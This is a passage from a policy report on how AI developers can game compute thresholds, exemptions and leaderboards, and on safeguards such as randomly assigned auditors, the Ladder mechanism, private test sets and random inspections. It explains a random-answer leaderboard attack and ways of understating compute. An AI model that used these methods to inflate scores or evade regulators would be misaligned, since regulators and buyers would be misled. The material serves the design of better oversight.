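|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, argument against the stricter tier | European Commission | Developer's forecasts and test results | Fewer | Until the facts change or the Commission reverses it | No list of accepted arguments |
| EU, designation | European Commission | Annex XIII criteria | More | No end date; reassessment possible after six months | List of systemic-risk models |
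| EU, Article 6(3) | Provider | Its own written assessment | Fewer | Until an authority reclassifies the system | Entry in a database |
| Canada, deduction for safeguards | Formula, using the department's answers | Questionnaire | Fewer | Until the next assessment | Answers and score |
| US, determination or waiver | Agency | Its own written findings | Fewer | Until the agency revokes or changes it | Summaries |
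| OpenAI, competitor clause | OpenAI | Its view of another developer's safeguards | Fewer | No fixed term | Announcement by OpenAI |

Most of these exceptions reduce duties, and the party that benefits supplies most of the evidence. Designation is the only one in the table that adds duties, and it requires officials to find a model that its developer has no reason to bring to their attention. An exception process can therefore work well in every case and still correct far more mistakes that impose unnecessary duties than mistakes that omit necessary ones.

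Parties that decide for themselves also tend to disclose more under these rules. A Canadian department must publish its answers, while the Commission can remove a model from the stricter tier without telling the public. Publication can only partly substitute for independent judgement, because outsiders can criticise a department's answers but can't overrule them.

### Correction or erosion

An exception is useful when the score is wrong. Without one, the developer of a harmless model above a compute threshold has to pay for evaluations that protect nobody, and officials have to read them. If the Commission refused all exceptions, developers of harmless models would also have a stronger reason to manipulate their compute estimates, because they would have no honest way to avoid the evaluations.

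Whether a process of this kind does more good than harm depends on how many of the models above the line are harmless. Suppose there are 50, of which 10 are harmless, and every developer applies for an exception. If officials grant exceptions to 90 per cent of the harmless models and mistakenly to 10 per cent of the risky ones, they exempt 9 harmless models and 4 risky ones. This is worthwhile only if failing to examine a risky model does less than 2.25 times (9/4) as much damage as needlessly examining a harmless one, which seems unlikely for the most serious risks.

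If 30 of the 50 are harmless, the same officials release 27 harmless models and 2 risky ones, and the ratio rises to 13.5 harmless models for each risky one. Exceptions are therefore most accurate when a threshold is badly out of date. The EU's compute threshold will probably become more outdated as more ordinary models pass it. But if officials released 29 of 50 models, their exceptions would in effect have replaced the threshold as the rule. Developers would depend on the reasoning in decisions they might never have seen, and companies with experienced lawyers would have an advantage.

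Each exception also makes the next one harder to refuse. If the Commission releases a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP because of its modest test results, a competitor with similar figures can reasonably demand the same treatment. A third developer's model might have slightly better results and a little more compute. Officials could decide each case consistently with the one before and still end up releasing a model they would have kept in the tier if they had seen it first. The developers with the strongest objections to the threshold will already be exempt, so they have less reason to ask for a better one.

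Giving exceptions expiry dates and recording them publicly could limit this accumulation. Without these measures, a regulator may struggle to tell whether the exceptions are justified corrections or the rule has gradually stopped applying.

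## Safeguards and how they have been tested

Researchers have proposed many safeguards against gaming and score drift but have tested only a few. The strongest evidence comes from pollution control in India, where four economists changed who chose and paid factories' auditors and measured the effect on the audits and on pollution.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor could win business by being lenient. The state could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at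 a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

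Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings of particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
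| New | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particulate limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms taking part.

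Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. This difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was only slightly over. Better audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

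The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers also caution that the engineers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period. About 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform didn't significantly change that.

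Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, a preset fee and re-checks by academic experts in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

### Independent audits of AI developers

An AI developer that lets outsiders test its models usually has considerable influence over what they test, when they test it and what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Outside experts would interview staff and get access to confidential material, such as training processes and compute records. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An auditor with this access could check a compute estimate against the underlying records, or find an unreleased teacher model used to train a small commercial one.

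The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second requires more confidential evidence, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception at the fourth level, but the third and fourth are not yet feasible, so even a good audit might miss something a developer was hiding.

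To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties and that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It calls for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models and may benefit from greater demand for audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

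An Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, provides for audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. How well any such law works depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Employers covered by New York City's hiring law hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories used to do. A regulator could instead charge developers a fee, put the money in a central fund and assign the auditors itself.

The main difficulty in copying Gujarat's system for AI is the shortage of auditors. Gujarat had 42 firms auditing the plants in the first year of the experiment. If an AI regulator had only three qualified auditors, and one also advised the developer while another had just hired several of its staff, only one would be left to assign. Even without these conflicts, random assignment would give each developer the same auditor about every third year, and an auditor who expects to return has a reason to stay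 on good terms with the developer. The regulator would also need a separate group to do the re-checks. Gujarat used colleges that never audited these plants themselves, and a government testing institute might do this for AI.

Re-checks also work better for pollution than for AI, because auditors and engineers measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same equipment. Two honest teams testing the same AI model could get scores 10 points or more apart if they used different harnesses. Before tying auditors' pay to how closely their results agree, a regulator would have to specify the harness, the model version and the number of attempts. Auditors would then agree more often, but any fault in the specification would affect all their results.

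An AI auditor would also take much longer to understand a developer than a pollution auditor takes to sample a chimney. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. This spreads the time spent learning over a longer assignment, though it also gives the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

### Publishing a score only when it clearly improves

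Independent auditors can catch false reports, but a leaderboard can become misleading even if every report is true. Each score on a held-out test set reveals a little about the hidden answers, so people who submit often enough can fit their systems to those answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme way to game a leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of yes-or-no questions, someone submits many sets of random answers and keeps those that score above 50 per cent. For each question, they then choose the answer that most of these sets gave. Each set they kept was right slightly more often than chance, so the combined answers score higher still. In a simulation, the combined answers scored much better than chance on the 4,000 leaderboard questions but were right only about half the time on 8,000 others.

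The Ladder is a rule that limits what a submitter can learn from published scores. The operator keeps a record of the best error rate so far and sets a minimum improvement, η. If a new submission beats the record by more than η, the operator publishes its error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the operator shows the old record. With η at 1 percentage point and a record of 20 per cent, a submission with 19.4 per cent errors would get "20", while one with 18.6 per cent would get "19".

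A submitter therefore learns nothing from most random submissions except that they did not set a record. The published error rate can also improve only about 100 times in steps of 1 point, however many submissions arrive, which limits the total information leaked.

Blum and Hardt use this limit to prove a guarantee. If k is the number of submissions and n the number of test questions, then with a suitable η the published record differs from the true error rate of the best submission by at most about

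(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

with high probability, leaving out a constant factor. Under the ordinary method, where the operator reports every score precisely, the attack can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). With 10,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies that error tenfold, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 12 per cent.

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also proves that no method can guarantee a leaderboard error below about √(log(k)/n) for k submissions scored on n test examples, even if participants choose all their submissions in advance. Some submissions score well by luck, which a developer can exploit by testing many versions and publishing the best. The Ladder mechanism can't remove that luck, but it prevents participants from using earlier scores to gain much more.

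It's hard to choose one η for a whole competition, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. A submission must beat the record by more than the standard error of the difference between the two. If two systems get different results on 5 per cent of 4,000 questions, the improvement must exceed about 0.35 percentage points. This version has no formal guarantee, but it resisted the random-answer attack well.

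The researchers also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. The rankings hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. Since the participants hadn't overfitted much, this result mainly suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

Its drawback is that small but real improvements go unreported. The general bound also requires large tests, because halving it takes roughly eight times as many questions.

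Multiple accounts weaken the protection because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that enters 27 versions under different names is in a similar position to someone with 27 accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place in the ranking instead of to each team, so it doesn't matter who owns which account.

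The Ladder also assumes that participants see only their scores. It does not protect a benchmark whose answers are already public, which is why many evaluators keep even the questions private.

### Keeping test questions private

A private holdout should stop developers from training on the test, but its effects are harder to predict when developers, customers and funders all respond to it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this by simulating six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, the media and 51 groups of customers.

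Each simulated developer has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks with tools). A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus random error, and the evaluator publishes the developer's best score so far. The developers don't know the weights, but they learn from their scores which abilities seem to raise them, and invest in those. Customers, funders and the regulator then respond, and the cycle repeats for 40 rounds. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, while in others fixed rules did.

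Customers' satisfaction depends on the same six abilities, weighted by each group's needs. For each of 13 benchmarks, under five designs, the researchers measured the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark tests.

| Design | What developers are scored on |
|---|---|
| All public | Published questions |
| Mixed | 8 public, 3 partly private and 2 private benchmarks |
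| Mostly private | Mainly private questions, with weights slightly different from the public ones |
| All private | Private questions, with weights more clearly different |
| Private, same weights | Private questions that test the same abilities in the same proportions |

In the runs with language models, when the evaluator went from all public to all private, the gap narrowed on 10 benchmarks and widened on 3 (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap also widened slightly on a fourth benchmark, which tested resistance to adversarial inputs.

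Whether a model scores higher or lower on the private test depends on which abilities gain weight. A hypothetical model that scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning would get 60.5 on a public medical test that is 65 per cent knowledge and 35 per cent reasoning. If the private version were 45 per cent knowledge and 55 per cent reasoning, the model would get 66.5. It would be no more useful to doctors who need medical knowledge, so the gap between its score and its usefulness to them would grow by 6 points. On a test mainly of reasoning, a similar shift towards knowledge would lower the score, because reasoning is the model's stronger ability.

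In the simulation, developers had invested heavily in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so the private clinical test made their systems look better than they were. When the private questions used the same weights as the public ones, the gap did not widen consistently on any benchmark.

Dave and colleagues built the difference in weights into the model, so the simulation can't show that real private tests differ from public ones in this way. The weights also stand in for several things at once, including memorised questions and training aimed at the test. In the fixed-rule runs, at least 93 per cent of the change came directly from scoring with different weights, and very little came from developers changing what they invested in. Which benchmarks are affected also depends on the starting conditions. When the researchers included a test of specialist expertise from the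 start of some fixed-rule runs, the clinical and legal gaps never widened.

They present the results as hypotheses, and this one should be fairly easy to test. An evaluator could give a private test and its public version to models released before either version existed. If the models' average score or ranking differs a lot between the two versions, they probably don't measure the same abilities. The evaluator would have to do some extra testing, in addition to writing private questions and replacing any that leak.

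### Disclosing every version and publishing an audit trail

The remaining proposals are untested. One would have leaderboard operators publish every version that a developer tests privately, with its score. This addresses selective submission directly, because readers would know the number of versions and could estimate how correlated their scores are. They would no longer need a sensitivity curve to judge how many hidden versions it would take to explain a lead.

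An operator such as Arena already has these records, so collecting them would take little work. Developers would lose some secrecy about their plans, although the operator could use code names and delay publication until after release. The larger weakness is that a developer can test privately somewhere else. If it compares 50 versions using its own paid voters and sends the best two to the leaderboard, the public record will show only two. The private tests would give the developer less chance to benefit from random error in the leaderboard scores, because those depend on new votes, but they could still help it find the style that voters prefer.

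In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail covering the test as well as the submissions. It would report how people checked the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the marking depends on and what they did about leaked answers. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the operator would publish a second score for that part. A buyer who saw 70 per cent overall and 55 per cent on the cleaner tasks would know to be cautious about the overall score.

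When OpenAI withdrew support for the coding test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, it found that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish which tasks had failed in either test, so outsiders couldn't recalculate old scores with those tasks removed. He would apply the same standard of disclosure to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders currently can't check.

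An audit trail takes expert time. In OpenAI's second audit, five engineers had to review each suspect task. An audit trail wouldn't stop anyone from exploiting a flaw before the reviewers find it. And if it describes the remaining flaws in detail, it could help developers exploit them until someone repairs the test.

### Checking a random sample below the threshold

A regulator that examines only systems above a threshold learns very little about those just below it. Random checks of those systems would give their developers a reason to report honestly, if the penalty for misreporting is large enough.

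Let s be what a developer saves by understating its figure, q the chance that the regulator catches it and F the penalty. A developer that is caught pays F and loses the saving. Understating is unprofitable if

q × F > (1 − q) × s, that is, if F > s × (1 − q) / q.

If the regulator examines 5 per cent of low-scoring systems and always recognises an understated figure, the penalty must be more than 19 times the saving to deter understatement. A developer that avoids €10 million of testing and paperwork would have to face a fine of over €190 million.

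| Share of systems examined | Chance that an examination reveals the understatement | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 39 |
| 5% | 100% | 19 |
| 20% | 100% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 |

Many companies couldn't pay a fine of €190 million. If the law capped fines at 6 per cent of turnover, as the Digital Services Act does, only a company with a turnover of more than about €3.2 billion could be fined that much. The required penalty is lower if gaming itself costs the developer something, or if the developer would also lose customers by being caught.

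The regulator can get more from the same number of checks by concentrating them near the threshold. Suppose 200 systems report figures below the threshold, 20 of them close to it, and officials can examine ten. Spreading the checks evenly would give each system a 5 per cent chance of examination. If officials instead make eight of the checks among the 20 close systems, each of those has a 40 per cent chance, and a penalty of 1.5 times the saving is enough to deter understatement. The other 180 systems would share two checks, so a developer could almost always avoid examination by understating its figure by a large amount. However, large understatements are probably easier to recognise from a model's performance.

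High penalties also risk punishing developers heavily for honest mistakes. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so an inspector will sometimes find that a careful developer reported too little. The regulator would need to fine only developers that departed from their own documented method or withheld information, which is harder to prove than a wrong number.

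Random checks deter gaming and produce evidence about it, but small samples don't reveal much. If ten checks find no understatement, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 50 clean checks, the upper limit falls to about 6 per cent. The burden falls mostly on developers of harmless systems, who must open their records despite having done nothing wrong.

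### Recalibration and exceptions that expire

Scheduled recalibration is meant to correct score drift. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, a threshold meant to track those runs falls behind by a factor of 1.4 in three months and a factor of two in six months. Casper and colleagues suggest these two intervals in their accounting principles.

Setting the dates in advance would also reduce suspicion about motives. For example, a published schedule would have shown whether Artificial Analysis had planned its new index before GPT-6 Astra's release.

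Frequent revisions make planning harder for developers, since a large model may take longer than three months to plan and train. A regulator could apply the threshold in force when training begins, but several thresholds would then be in use at once. Thresholds set by an automatic formula can be manipulated. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest reported training run, the leading developer can lower it for everyone by reporting too little compute, or raise it by reporting too much.

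The corresponding proposal for exceptions would give each one an expiry date, stated reasons and an entry in a public log. The log could record the rule, the general type of evidence, the date of the decision and the expiry date, without revealing trade secrets. Other developers could see which arguments succeed, and outsiders could count the exceptions.

An expiry date on exemptions gives officials a second chance to catch mistakes. In the earlier example, they exempted 27 harmless models and 2 risky ones out of 50. If they judged the exempt models afresh a year later with the same accuracy, the expected number of exempt risky models would fall to 0.2. However, they would have to review 29 cases and would wrongly withdraw exemptions from about three harmless models. The benefit depends on new evidence, such as test results in place of forecasts, because officials who read the same documents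 again would probably repeat their mistakes.

### Secrecy and the right to contest a score

Several of these safeguards depend on hiding information from the developers whose systems are scored, which makes unfair results harder to challenge. If the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had been private, for example, a developer whose correct solutions the test rejected would have seen only a low score. Keeping a composite score's weights secret makes it harder to concentrate on the easiest component, but it also prevents anyone from arguing that safety should count for more.

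Brundage and colleagues recommend guarding audit criteria against gaming and giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

One safeguard is to publish the judgements behind a score while keeping the individual questions secret. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that people can contest such judgements only if they can see them and recognise them as choices. For example, when OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This cautious choice raises the measured capability. Anyone who knows about it can argue for or against it, but knowing about it doesn't help a developer memorise the test. Lena proposes that the regulator maintain a public list of the points where developers make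 such choices, and that each developer record what it decided and why. The regulator could then compare developers, although developers would have more documents to write and could still give vague reasons.

Individual questions are harder to deal with, because a developer may need to see them to prove that the marking was wrong. An evaluator could let an independent expert inspect the disputed questions in confidence, or show them to the developer and then retire them. Showing them is more convincing to the developer but uses up questions. If each dispute exposes 20 questions and there are 15 disputes a year, an evaluator with 1,000 private questions must replace 300 of them each year.

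Random selection needs less secrecy because only the choice of cases has to stay hidden. The auditors in Gujarat knew that engineers would repeat 20 per cent of their readings, and they learned the formula for their pay before it took effect. They didn't know which readings the engineers would repeat, but they didn't need to know that to object to either rule.
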